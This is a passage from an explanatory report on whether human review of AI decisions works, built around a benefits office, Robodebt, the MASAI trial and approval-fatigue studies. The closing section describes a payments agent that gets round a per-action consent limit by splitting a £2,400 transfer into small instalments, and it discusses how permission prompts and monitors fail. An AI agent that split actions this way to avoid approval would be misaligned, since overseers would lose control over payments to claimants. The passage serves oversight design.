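People with AI therefore did better than people without it, but on average they did worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The relevant comparison depends on what the office is allowed to choose. If the law requires a caseworker to decide, the office is choosing whether to give her AI recommendations, and the first row supports giving them. If the office may also let the system decide alone, the last row is a reason to doubt that she should have the final say where the system is more accurate than she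 is.

A decision task here means choosing from a fixed set of options, such as granting or refusing a claim. Writing a letter to explain the refusal would be a creation task. The gain for creation tasks was estimated from only 34 measurements and could be zero, though the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work contains routine parts that people can leave to the AI, whereas in most of the decision experiments the person and the AI each made the whole decision.

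In one experiment, giving people the final say lowered accuracy on one task and raised it on another, compared with using the AI system alone. The system was right 73 percent of the time on both. In the first task, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. They were right 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with the system's advice, so for every 100 reviews they must have rejected at least four of the system's correct answers, and more if they corrected any of its mistakes. In the second task, people identified birds in photographs. They were right 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with advice, so for every 100 photographs they must have corrected at least 17 of the system's 27 mistakes.

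Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine. If so, the caseworkers' final check at the benefits office could go from useful to harmful just because the office bought a more accurate system.

These experiments tested technology that is now outdated, and their results varied widely for reasons that the analysis only partly explains. Most of them used tasks and software built for research, with participants ranging from doctors to students and online workers. The benefits office cannot predict its own result from the average, but it can measure the same three things: how well its caseworkers perform alone, how well the system performs alone, and how well the two perform together.

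### Radiologists and judges

Professionals can also use AI advice poorly. In an experiment reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had radiologists read X-rays with and without AI predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The history improved their diagnoses, but the predictions did not consistently help. The radiologists gave the AI system's prediction too little weight compared with their own reading, and did not allow for the fact that both came from the same image. Unless radiologists could correct these mistakes, the researchers favoured giving most cases to either a radiologist or the AI system alone, and few to a radiologist with AI assistance.

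A different radiology experiment from 2023, which the EDPS describes, found the opposite mistake. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms, and an AI system suggested a standard diagnostic category for each one. When the suggestion was wrong, the radiologists were significantly less accurate, whatever their level of experience. A doctor can make both mistakes if she cannot tell the system's good predictions from its bad ones. Training her to trust the system more would then improve her decisions for some patients but worsen them for others.

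Both experiments tested recommendation. Under approval before action, a radiologist could confirm the suggested category with a click and would have even less reason to form her own view, but neither experiment measured how much difference that makes.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023) examined real decisions by American judges, who could override an algorithm's recommendation on whether to release a defendant before trial. Most judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. A minority did better, and these judges seemed more likely to use relevant information that the algorithm lacked. Because average results would hide such people, an office could have senior officials re-examine a sample of each caseworker's overrides and give the final say to the caseworkers whose overrides prevent more mistakes than they cause.

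The algorithms in these studies were specialised prediction programs. A chatbot that argues for its answer in fluent prose might influence people more.

### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, studied that influence in three experiments at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School. They use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of reasoning for oneself. A person using a calculator, by contrast, hands over one step but keeps control of the problem.

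Participants attempted seven puzzles that each had a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 pence, but it costs 5. Some participants could consult a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had hidden instructions to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation. They could ask it as much as they liked, or not at all, and they typed the final answer themselves.

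In the first experiment, with 359 people, those without the chatbot got 45.8 percent of the puzzles right. Those with access got 71.0 percent right when the chatbot had the right answer and 31.5 percent when it had the wrong one. They consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 92.7 percent of its right answers and 79.8 percent of its wrong ones. Access also raised their confidence by almost 12 percentage points, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

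Surrender did not make these people less accurate overall. The average of 71.0 and 31.5 percent is about 51 percent, compared with 45.8 percent for people working alone. If they behaved the same way with a chatbot that was right 95 percent of the time, they would get about 69 percent of the puzzles right. That is much better than people without the chatbot and much worse than the chatbot itself, as in the earlier experiments where AI had the advantage.

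A second experiment gave some of its 485 participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. The time limit lowered accuracy on a puzzle without the chatbot from 46.9 to 32.6 percent, but it did not clearly make people less selective about the chatbot's advice. Those who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers 72.3 percent of the time with the limit and 74.6 percent of the time without the limit. A caseworker with two minutes per file may therefore have trouble because her own reasoning is worse, even if she is no more inclined to defer.

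The third experiment, with 450 people, tested whether money and feedback would reduce surrender. About half the participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3 percent of the wrong answers they received, compared with 20.0 percent in the control group, and also followed more of the right ones. But they still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. Because the same people received both the money and the feedback, the experiment cannot show which helped.

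Wharton Executive Education (2026) presents the findings as significant for anyone who manages people. But the puzzles are quite unlike managerial work, because they are designed to make a wrong answer attractive, and the chatbot gave that answer. Newer models would solve the puzzles, but this matters little because Shaw and Nave scripted the chatbot's answers. It may matter more that people in 2026 have had longer to learn what chatbots get wrong.

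The experiments tested human-initiated consultation, because participants chose when to ask. People who ask may be less sure of themselves than those who don't, so Shaw and Nave's acceptance rates cannot be applied to recommendation, where every caseworker sees a proposal on every claim. Most participants who asked took the answer they were given, right or wrong, which weakens the argument for consultation that caseworkers who ask their own questions will keep thinking for themselves.

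### When checking is not worth the effort

Deferring to a machine need not be a mistake in reasoning. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, set out a model of a rational person who decides whether to accept a system's advice or work out the answer herself. In the model, a correct decision earns her γ, a wrong one costs her β, and working out the answer costs her λ in time and effort. She accepts the advice whenever

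P(AI) ≥ P(H) − λ/(γ + β)

where P(AI) is the system's chance of being right and P(H) is her own chance if she does the work. The last term is the accuracy she is willing to give up to avoid the effort.

Suppose a caseworker gains £2 from a right decision and loses £2 from a wrong one, and the effort of working through a file costs her the equivalent of 40 pence. Working through the file is then worthwhile only if it raises her chance of being right by more than 10 percentage points (0.4/4). If she would be right 92 percent of the time, she accepts the proposal of any system with at least an 82 percent chance of being right. She does this even if she knows all of these numbers, so a confidence score or a lesson about automation bias would not change her choice.

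Some of this deference is reasonable, because the referral rule also lets the office accept a few more errors in return for less work. But she weighs the effort against the £4 she has at stake, while Tomas may lose his income. If an error costs £500 and a review costs £20, as before, the office would want her to do the work whenever it made her more than 4 percentage points more accurate than the system, but she does it only when the gain is more than 10 points.

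The formula also explains the problem with Robodebt's targets. If managers reward speed and ignore accuracy, γ + β is close to zero, and even a small effort is not worth making. Managers who discourage overrides, as some did in Poland, instead make it harder to disagree.

The model predicts that the caseworker will defer more under approval before action than under recommendation. Under recommendation, she must write and send the letter whatever she decides, so disagreeing adds only the time to investigate. Under approval before action, she can agree with one click, but disagreeing may mean investigating the claim and then redoing the system's work. The office could reduce this difference by letting her change the outcome with one click and having the system redraft the letter.

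A bonus for independent work could also remove the gap. In the model, this happens when the person receives a bonus of θ = λ/P(H) for each correct answer she works out herself. For the caseworker above, the bonus would be about 43 pence per correct decision.

Holstein and colleagues tried this with 180 online participants, who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs. An image-recognition program suggested a label for each photograph and showed its confidence. Participants either accepted the label or chose one themselves. All three groups could earn up to £1.80.

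| | No bonus | Fixed bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for a correct answer | 6p | 3p | 3p |
| Extra pay for a correct independent answer | None | 3p | 6p, only where the program's confidence was low |
| Share of suggestions accepted | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Overall accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people usually beat the program | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Photographs completed, out of 30 | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

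Both bonuses greatly reduced reliance on the program, but the fixed bonus did not improve accuracy. Some people collected it without thinking by choosing to answer independently and then entering the label the program had suggested. This was much more common with the fixed bonus than without one. A benefits office that paid caseworkers for every "independent" decision could expect the same behavior.

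The targeted bonus raised accuracy most on the photographs where people usually did better than the program. Holstein and colleagues report that this gain and the overall gain were statistically significant. But the overall gain was only 0.09 standard deviations. A study with 60 people per group could not normally distinguish so small a gain from chance, so the result depends heavily on how the analysis weighted the participants. The fall in reliance was large enough to be convincing without the weighting.

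The targeted bonus also slowed people down. Multiplying the averages gives about 15 photographs judged correctly per person, compared with 16 without a bonus. This comparison is rough, but an office with a backlog would want to know whether more careful caseworkers settled fewer claims correctly each day.

Of the experiments described here, this one is the closest to approval before action, because participants could accept the suggestion and finish the task with a single choice. However, they faced no appeals, and mislabelling a photograph did not cause anyone to lose their income.

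### What defenders of the final say can answer

Knowing something the system does not helps a person improve on its decisions only if the person can tell when that information should change the decision. A caseworker who has met a claimant, for example, may realise that he misunderstood a question on the form. The bird photographs, the clinical histories and the better judges all suggest that people with useful knowledge can improve on a machine. But most of the judges also had the defendant in front of them or other information that the algorithm lacked, and their overrides still made decisions worse.

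Another answer is that a final human decision serves purposes besides accuracy. The experiments in the meta-analysis measured how well people performed a task. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that comparing people with and without AI makes sense where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. Someone who believes Tomas is owed a human decision could accept every number in this section and still want a caseworker to decide.

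Green's objection applies to these purposes too, because a caseworker who has not read the file can neither give her own reasons nor show Tomas any consideration. Whether human review makes decisions fairer also needs testing. The EU's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment on hiring and lending decisions with 1,400 professionals, some of whom received recommendations from an AI system that either was or was not designed to reduce bias. The EDPS reports that the professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and that they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. An employer's staff may therefore fail to correct a biased system because they put the employer's interests first.

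The sceptics' evidence may also reflect a poor division of work between people and AI. Only three of the 106 experiments in the meta-analysis gave them separate parts of the task in advance. On average, these combinations did slightly better than either people or AI alone, though the result could be due to chance. The benefits office could divide the work similarly. Software would add up the payslips, and the caseworker would decide which payments count instead of accepting or rejecting a finished refusal.

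The European Data Protection Supervisor adopts four conditions for effective oversight from a 2024 paper by Sterz and colleagues. The person overseeing the system needs a means to intervene, the relevant information, the freedom to override the system, and intentions that fit her role. An office can meet the first two largely through software, but the other two depend on how managers treat someone who slows the work down by disagreeing.

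In the meta-analysis, two popular improvements, having the AI system explain its answer and having it state its confidence, made no significant difference. Explanations can also do harm. In a 2021 experiment that the EDPS cites, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for invented patients, and their choices became significantly worse when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation. In Tomas's case, "average earnings of £1,100 exceed the limit of £1,000" is an explanation of this kind. Showing the third payslip next to the calculation would be more useful, because the caseworker could see what the system had counted.

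Practice without the system may help too. According to the column in The Straits Times, airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand from time to time to keep their skills, and caseworkers could likewise decide some claims before seeing a proposal. Feedback is harder to provide. Participants in the third Wharton experiment learned at once whether each answer was right, while a caseworker who wrongly refuses Tomas's claim may not find out for months, or ever if he doesn't appeal. The office could mix in settled claims and tell her the correct result immediately, but she would learn only about the kinds of mistake the office had already discovered.

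## Whether people can handle the exceptions an AI system refers to them

Under exception handling, the system decides most claims itself and refers only the rest to a caseworker. This protects claimants only if the system refers the claims it would get wrong, the caseworker recognises the problem, and she still has time to act. Suppose the system would get 100 claims wrong if nobody stepped in. It refers 90 of them, the caseworker recognises the problem in 80 percent of those, and 90 percent of her corrections come in time. The office then prevents only about 65 of the 100 mistakes, even though each step succeeds at least 80 percent of the time.

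The system would never refer Tomas's claim to her, because his payslips are complete and it has high confidence in the total. But a large Swedish breast-screening trial suggests that referral can work well under the right conditions.

### The MASAI trial

Sweden offers women aged 40 to 74 a mammogram every 18 months to two years, and two radiologists normally read each scan. In the MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), an AI program decided whether a scan needed one reader or two. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to AI-supported or standard reading between April 2021 and December 2022.

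The program, Transpara, gave each scan in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans that scored 9 or lower, and two read those that scored 10, which were 7.2 percent of the total. The program also marked suspicious areas on scans that scored 8 or higher. Radiologists could see the score from the start but were told to turn on the marks only at the end of their own reading.

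*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the results of at least two years of follow-up, shown in the last two rows of the table.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
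| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers detected | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all cancers that screening detected | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44.2 percent fewer readings and found 29 percent more cancers (95 percent confidence interval 9 to 51 percent), with almost the same number of false alarms.

Finding more cancers does not always help, because some grow too slowly to ever harm the woman. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, and this increase was mostly in small tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue. About half of that increase was in the most aggressive grade, and none was in the least aggressive.

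An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose between screening rounds, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Some grow quickly after a clear scan, and others were already there but the readers missed them. The rate was 12 percent lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher, so the difference may be due to chance. The researchers set out to show that AI-supported reading was no more than 20 percent worse on this measure, and they did. AJMC's *AI-Supported Mammography Caught More Cancers During Screening* (2026) lists a reduced rate of interval cancers among its main points, which overstates the evidence.

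### Why mammograms suited referral

MASAI tested an arrangement with more human review than exception handling, because at least one radiologist read every scan. If the program gave too low a score to a scan that showed cancer, one radiologist still read it instead of two, whereas nobody reviews a claimant's case that the benefits system fails to refer.

The program was also good at picking out scans that needed closer reading. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* tested the same program on past scans and found that version 1.7, which MASAI used, gave the top score to 87.1 percent of the cancers that screening had detected and 45.0 percent of interval cancers, which screening had not detected. Under MASAI's rule, two readers would have examined those scans. A newer version gave the top score to 93.5 percent of the detected cancers, but the figure for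 interval cancers was almost unchanged at 44.5 percent. An office that tested a new version only on mistakes its staff had already found could therefore overestimate the improvement.

Most of the radiologists were experienced. Of the 16 who took part, 14 had more than five years' experience and 11 read more than 5,000 scans a year. They could also use the score to see roughly how likely cancer was. Hernström and colleagues intended this to make readers more alert on high-risk scans and less prone to false alarms on low-risk ones.

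Radiologists were also willing to disagree with the program. It flagged about 1 percent of scans as extra-high risk, and radiologists had instructions to recall the women flagged unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They recalled only 38.9 percent of them. Recalling them all would have produced many more false alarms.

Radiologists could also learn from their decisions, because further tests showed whether a woman they had recalled had cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that in the interim results for the first 80,033 women, screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that was not statistically significant. The gap had widened by the end of the trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have learned to work with the program, though chance could also explain the change.

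Finally, the radiologists had time to decide because, as Lund University explains, they read the images after the woman's visit. A radiologist who was unsure could send a scan to a meeting where two colleagues decided together. The 342 scans that the software failed to analyse went through standard double reading. This was a safe default, but it was available only because the clinics still had radiologists who could do the double reading.

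A benefits office could copy some breast-screening practices. It could send difficult files to two caseworkers, since a claim can usually wait a day for a second opinion. But payslips vary more than mammograms from a single make of machine, and the office has no test like a biopsy to show whether a refusal was right.

The trial has limits even within medicine. It tested one AI program in one part of Sweden, and it tested the scores and the marks together, so it can't show how much each contributed. The AI group also had fewer detected cancers of one type, invasive lobular cancer (31 against 40). The difference may be due to chance, but an office should look for such gaps in its own results.

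How a clinic uses the program also seems to matter. Hernström and colleagues cite two earlier studies, in Sweden and Hungary, where adding AI increased detection by only 4 to 5 percent. In those studies, AI acted as an extra reader or sent scans above a threshold to a meeting. The software also differed, so the workflow may explain only part of the gap.

### The better the system, the rarer the practice

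MASAI's radiologists kept reading ordinary scans every day, but caseworkers under exception handling would no longer decide ordinary claims. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge warned about this kind of arrangement in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which considered factories and aircraft where a machine did the routine work and a person took over when something went wrong. Her paper argues from earlier studies rather than from an experiment of her own.

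Bainbridge observed that designers who think people are unreliable automate as much as they can and leave the operator whatever they could not work out how to automate. The operator keeps the hardest parts of the job but loses the easy parts that kept her in practice. She is also likely to be needed when conditions are abnormal and the job takes more skill than usual.

Suppose an office has 20 caseworkers and receives 400 claims a year that involve back pay. If the caseworkers decide all of these claims themselves, each handles 20 a year. If the system learns to decide 95 percent of them and refers the rest, each caseworker handles one a year, and it is probably among the hardest. As the system improves, caseworkers get less practice with the rule they must apply to the claims it refers.

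In Bainbridge's account, skills fade without practice because people recall knowledge more easily when they use it often, and they develop it by acting and seeing the result. Classroom instruction alone does not replace this. An operator also needs a sense of what is happening now. Bainbridge noted that people who controlled a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Similarly, a caseworker who opens a referred claim needs time to learn what the system has already checked and what it has assumed.

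The decline may not show at first. Bainbridge reported a concern that the new automated systems depended on the skills of operators who had once run their plants by hand, and that the next generation would not have those skills. The same could happen at the benefits office. Its first reviewers would have years of experience with ordinary claims, so a successful first year would be little evidence of how well people hired later would do.

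Asking caseworkers to watch the system's ordinary decisions would not solve the problem. Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Requiring caseworkers to keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. It is also hard for a caseworker to check a machine that the office bought because it decides better than she does. She can judge whether a result looks acceptable, but she cannot follow every step at the machine's speed.

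Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. At one plant she knew of, operators switched to manual control at night unless managers were present. A benefits office can provide this practice more cheaply than a factory by giving caseworkers a share of ordinary claims and a set of difficult old ones. No simulator can include a fault that nobody has imagined, so she thought training for extreme situations should teach general ways of solving problems rather than specific responses. Her last irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training.

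### When people have to take over

Experiments partly support this argument. Jamieson and Skraaning, in a reply to the automation researcher Kaber, discuss a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments by Onnasch and colleagues. The meta-analysis ranked the versions of the automation in each experiment from least to most automated, then correlated the ranking with people's performance. A correlation of 1 would mean that performance always rose with more automation, and a correlation of −1 would mean that it always fell.

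While the automation worked, the average correlation between the degree of automation and task performance was 0.51. When it broke down and people had to do the task by hand, the correlation was −0.34. People also tended to know less about what was going on as automation increased. Only nine of the experiments measured how well people took over. In five, more automation made people worse at taking over, and in the other four it made little or no difference or made them better.

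The harm seemed most likely when the machine went beyond analysing information to choosing what to do. In the benefits office, it would cross that line by proposing a refusal instead of only adding up a claimant's income. If the software stopped at the total, the caseworker would still get practice in making the decision.

These results predate today's AI systems, and they do not fully test what Bainbridge feared, because the experiments varied how much the machine did but not how many years a person had gone without practice. A referred claim is also less surprising than a sudden breakdown, because it arrives with a warning that something is unusual. The closest office parallel to a sudden breakdown is the system going offline, when caseworkers must decide every claim themselves.

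More broadly, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that anyone can use such data to predict performance in a reasonably complex system, which can produce behaviour that simple tasks never reveal. If they are right, the office should treat the meta-analysis as a reason to test its own staff, not as a forecast of how they will perform.

### Approval rates and approval fatigue

AI agents provide newer evidence on whether people notice what a system shows them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which users who keep getting permission requests stop paying close attention to them. It reports that users of Claude Code, a programming agent, accepted 93 percent of requests. Anthropic later reported a figure of 97 percent.

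These numbers look alarming, but they don't show how carefully people read. As before, m is the share of proposals that are wrong, and reviewers reject a share k of the wrong ones and a share s of the right ones. The overall rejection rate is then

R = m × k + (1 − m) × s

An office that counts approvals learns only R, and many combinations of the other three numbers produce the same R. In each invented case below, reviewers approve 97 percent of 1,000 proposals.

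| | Wrong proposals | Wrong proposals rejected | Right proposals rejected | Wrong proposals approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good system, careful reviewers | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Poor system, careless reviewers | 200 | 30 | 0 | 170 |
| Middling system, reviewers who reject at random | 100 | 3 | 27 | 97 |

Users approve plans less readily. Anthropic found that they rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presented before starting work. They may read plans more carefully because plans appear less often and cover more. But a user can reject a sound plan because she prefers another approach, so the rejection rate doesn't measure how well people detect errors.

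Anthropic tested whether people notice dangerous permission requests by having 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. During each session, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, rejected the command. Testers caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. The drop is consistent with fatigue, but people who click quickly also reach their fiftieth request sooner, so the later group may have been less careful from the start.

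Anthropic's automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The company published the results to support its decision to replace most permission requests with that check. The testers used a practice environment, where they had less to lose than people working on their own files. Both are reasons not to apply the 13.6 percent figure to benefits staff. Still, a dangerous command that nearly everyone approved is much stronger evidence of poor review than a high approval rate alone.

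Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems. Its experiment suggests that these reviews will help only if they are rare enough for people to take seriously, or if reviewers have to do more than click a button.

### Override rates, response times and refusal by default

IMDA recommends regular audits of human oversight in its 2026 framework. It suggests tracking how often people reject or modify an agent's actions, since a low override rate may signal rubber-stamping. As the table shows, a low rate may also mean that the system works well. The rate is more useful when it changes without an obvious reason. If caseworkers overturned 6 percent of refusals in March and 2 percent in June, and the software and the kinds of claims stayed the same, a manager should find out whether the caseworkers had stopped reading the claims.

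Making the override rate a target would make it a poor measure of how carefully people review proposals. A caseworker who must reject 5 percent of proposals can meet that target by rejecting the last ten of her 200 files without opening them.

Response times give clearer evidence, but only of very poor review. A caseworker who approves a refusal within four seconds has not read the 40 pages of documents it is based on. Taking ten minutes would not prove that she had, since she may have been interrupted. An experienced caseworker may need only a few seconds for a simple claim, so the office could set a minimum plausible reading time for each kind of claim and look into approvals that fall below it.

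IMDA also suggests using data to find reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from the norm. This could reveal a reviewer who approves everything without reading if her colleagues do read, but where most people approve everything, it would flag the few who read. In Anthropic's experiment, this method would have singled out the 143 testers who caught the dangerous command. The office should therefore treat a reviewer's unusual pattern as a reason to re-examine some of her decisions, and then judge her on whether they were right.

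IMDA's advice to deny an action when nobody can respond addresses a lack of time but not poor attention. It works when waiting is safe, as it is for a request to end a payment. Bainbridge considered the harder case of a fault that develops within seconds. A person cannot take over that quickly, so she thought the response had to be automatic and reliable, whatever it cost. If engineers could not provide that and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process.

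Refusal by default can also distort the override rate. Suppose caseworkers receive 1,000 requests, approve 900, reject 10 and leave 90 unanswered. If the software records every unanswered request as a rejection, the override rate appears to be 10 percent, though caseworkers rejected only 1 percent. The office should count unanswered requests separately. A rise in that count would show that the office was sending caseworkers more requests than they could handle.

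Besides these checks, IMDA recommends training reviewers to recognise common failures, such as an agent relying on an outdated policy. X0PA, a recruitment software company in the framework, teaches its users that its agents may misread unusual career paths. Similarly, a benefits office could teach caseworkers to look for back pay. It would still have to check whether they caught the mistake to know if the training worked.

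### Planting known errors

The office can measure this by planting errors, as Anthropic did. It adds settled claims, some with right proposals and some with wrong ones, to the normal queue instead of running a separate trial before launch. The software holds back any resulting letters, so the test can't harm claimants. The share of wrong proposals that caseworkers reject estimates k, and the share of right ones they reject estimates s.

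With those two numbers, the ordinary rejection rate becomes informative. Rearranging the formula gives the share of real proposals that are wrong:

m = (R − s) / (k − s)

Suppose caseworkers reject 3 percent of real proposals, 26 percent of the planted errors and 1 percent of the planted correct proposals. Then m is 0.02/0.25, or 8 percent, so about 80 of every 1,000 real proposals are wrong. Caseworkers catch about 21 of those and approve the other 59, and they also reject about nine correct ones. The office could not calculate these figures from the 97 percent approval rate alone.

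The estimate is reliable only to the extent that the planted errors are realistic. If the office plants refusals with the wrong claimant's name on them, caseworkers will catch most of them and seem more careful than they are. Real mistakes, such as the one in Tomas's claim, are harder to spot. The office should copy errors found through appeals and audits, and vary them so that staff don't learn to recognise the planted ones from earlier tests.

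The office should also plant few errors. Bainbridge called it a mistake to keep operators alert by making the computer fail more often, because they would stop trusting it. Many planted errors could have the same effect on caseworkers, who might start rejecting good proposals. They could also make the detection rate misleadingly high, since people who expect frequent errors look harder for them. The office can reduce the damage to trust by telling staff that it plants errors and revealing each one after they have decided the case. But staff may then read more carefully than usual, which helps claimants only while the tests continue.

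If each of ten caseworkers receives one planted error a day among her 200 files, the office has 200 results after four weeks. If they catch 60 percent, the true rate is probably within about seven percentage points of that. But each caseworker has had only 20 planted errors, so the margin for one person is about 22 points, which is too wide to justify ranking staff or disciplining anyone after a month.

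The office can also use planted claims to test referral separately from how well caseworkers handle the claims they receive. It could feed 50 old claims with back pay into the system as if they were new. If the system wrongly refused 20 of them and referred only eight of those to a caseworker, training caseworkers better would not fix the other 12, because caseworkers would never see them. The office would have to change the referral rule or the system.

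The office should also record when someone first opens each planted claim. If that usually happens on the third day, and the system sends unopened refusals after 48 hours, even caseworkers who recognise every error will usually be too late to stop wrong refusals.

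## Whether decisions can be sorted correctly in advance

An office can use planted errors and reading times to see how well its caseworkers check the claims they receive. But whether a caseworker receives a claim at all depends on the tier the office assigned to that kind of decision, usually before the system had handled any cases. Every tiered scheme therefore assumes that someone can tell in advance how serious a decision will be. Robodebt, the Australian scheme whose staff processed debt notices without proper review, also shows how much harm can come from decisions that each look modest.

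### Robodebt and the sum of small decisions

Australia's Department of Human Services designed Robodebt to recover welfare overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by the country's financial regulator, APRA. The software spread a person's yearly income from tax records evenly over the year and compared the result with the income they had reported while on benefits. If the average was higher, the department treated the difference as unreported income.

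Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the tax year, lost her job, and then claimed benefits while truthfully reporting no income. Averaging assigns A$1,000 of income to each of the year's 26 fortnights, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. The robodebt scheme would treat that A$13,000 as unreported income and ask her to repay benefits. *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, a Conversation article by an expert who wrote a report for the later inquiry, explains that averaging suited people with steady earnings all year. It was unlikely to be right for people without standard full-time hours, and especially for students, because the academic and tax years don't coincide.

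Averaging is sometimes correct. Tomas's office's rules require a three-month average for his claim. Australian payments, however, depended on what a person earned each fortnight, which a yearly average cannot show.

The department used algorithms to look for overpayments before Robodebt, according to Field's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*. Staff then looked into a mismatch before claiming a debt, for instance by asking an employer for payslips. Robodebt largely removed that check and left recipients to prove that the average was wrong, sometimes with payslips several years old.

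By the end of 2016, the scheme faced heavy public criticism. Tribunals rejected income averaging in many individual appeals, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, but the department kept using it for everyone else. The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019, and that November the government announced it would stop raising debts based solely on averaged income. In 2020 it settled a class action and reduced to zero every debt that relied on averaging, according to the Robodebt Royal Commission's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

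The totals depend on what is counted. The government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, and that the settlement came to A$1.2 billion. The Prime Minister of Australia's statement, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, refers to more than 500,000 victims.

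The royal commission, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023 and made 57 recommendations. It found the Robodebt scheme "neither fair nor legal" and "a costly failure of public administration, in both human and economic terms" (quoted in Barnold Law's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, 2023). It heard that officials had ignored serious questions and advice about the scheme's legality. Witnesses included mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. The broadcaster SBS reports that the commission recommended higher welfare payments instead of a compensation scheme, which it thought would be too complex to set up.

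Suppose an official in 2015 had scored a single debt notice. The average debt was at most about A$4,300 per person, which is a lot of money for someone on benefits. But the department could cancel a debt and refund what it had collected, so the official might have called the harm moderate and probably reversible. In Canada's scheme, those words describe Level II, where software may decide alone.

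An official who scored the stakes of a single Robodebt notice would have counted the harm to one household. To account for the other 400,000 people, the official would have had to score the method used to produce the notices. Canada's questionnaire scores whole projects, but it can give simple systems lower scores, and Robodebt's central calculation was only a division. The official would also have had to know that a refund could not undo everything that followed from a wrong notice.

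Small errors can do much more harm when they share a cause. In the benefits office, the system wrongly decides nine of the day's 180 travel refunds, which costs claimants £180. A faulty rule that refused all 180 would cost them £3,600. On an average day, the system also proposes wrongly ending one payment, which would do £2,000 of harm. The office's least serious kind of decision would therefore do the most harm until the rule was fixed. Small errors can also add up for one person. A claimant who loses a £20 refund every week is £1,040 poorer after a year, although no single decision was worth an official's time.

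### When minor steps combine

An AI agent can reach a serious result through steps that are each too small to need approval. Limits on single actions are common in ordinary organisations. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (Shariff, 2026) gives the example of a treasurer who may pay invoices but needs a department head's consent above $500.

Suppose the benefits office gives its payments agent a similar limit of £500. The agent wrongly concludes that the office owes a claimant £2,400 in arrears and pays her in six instalments of £400. The office could apply its limit in three ways.

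| What the office scores | When the agent needs consent | What happens to the six payments | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each action | A payment is above £500 | All six go out | Any large payment in small parts |
| The running total | Payments to one claimant pass £1,000 in 30 days | Two go out, and the third waits | Payments to several claimants who share a bank account |
| The whole task | The task will pay out more than £500 | None goes out before a caseworker approves the £2,400 | A task that grows after she approves it |

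Scoring each action is the easiest method to build, because the software only has to look at one payment at a time. It is also the easiest to get around, and an agent can do so without intending to. If the payment system rejects a transfer of £2,400, an agent that keeps trying may find that a transfer of £400 goes through.

A limit on the running total stops the agent after £800, even if nobody knows its plan. But the office must choose which payments to add together. A total for each claimant would miss money going to one bank account under several names, while a daily limit on all the agent's payments might stop it halfway through its normal work.

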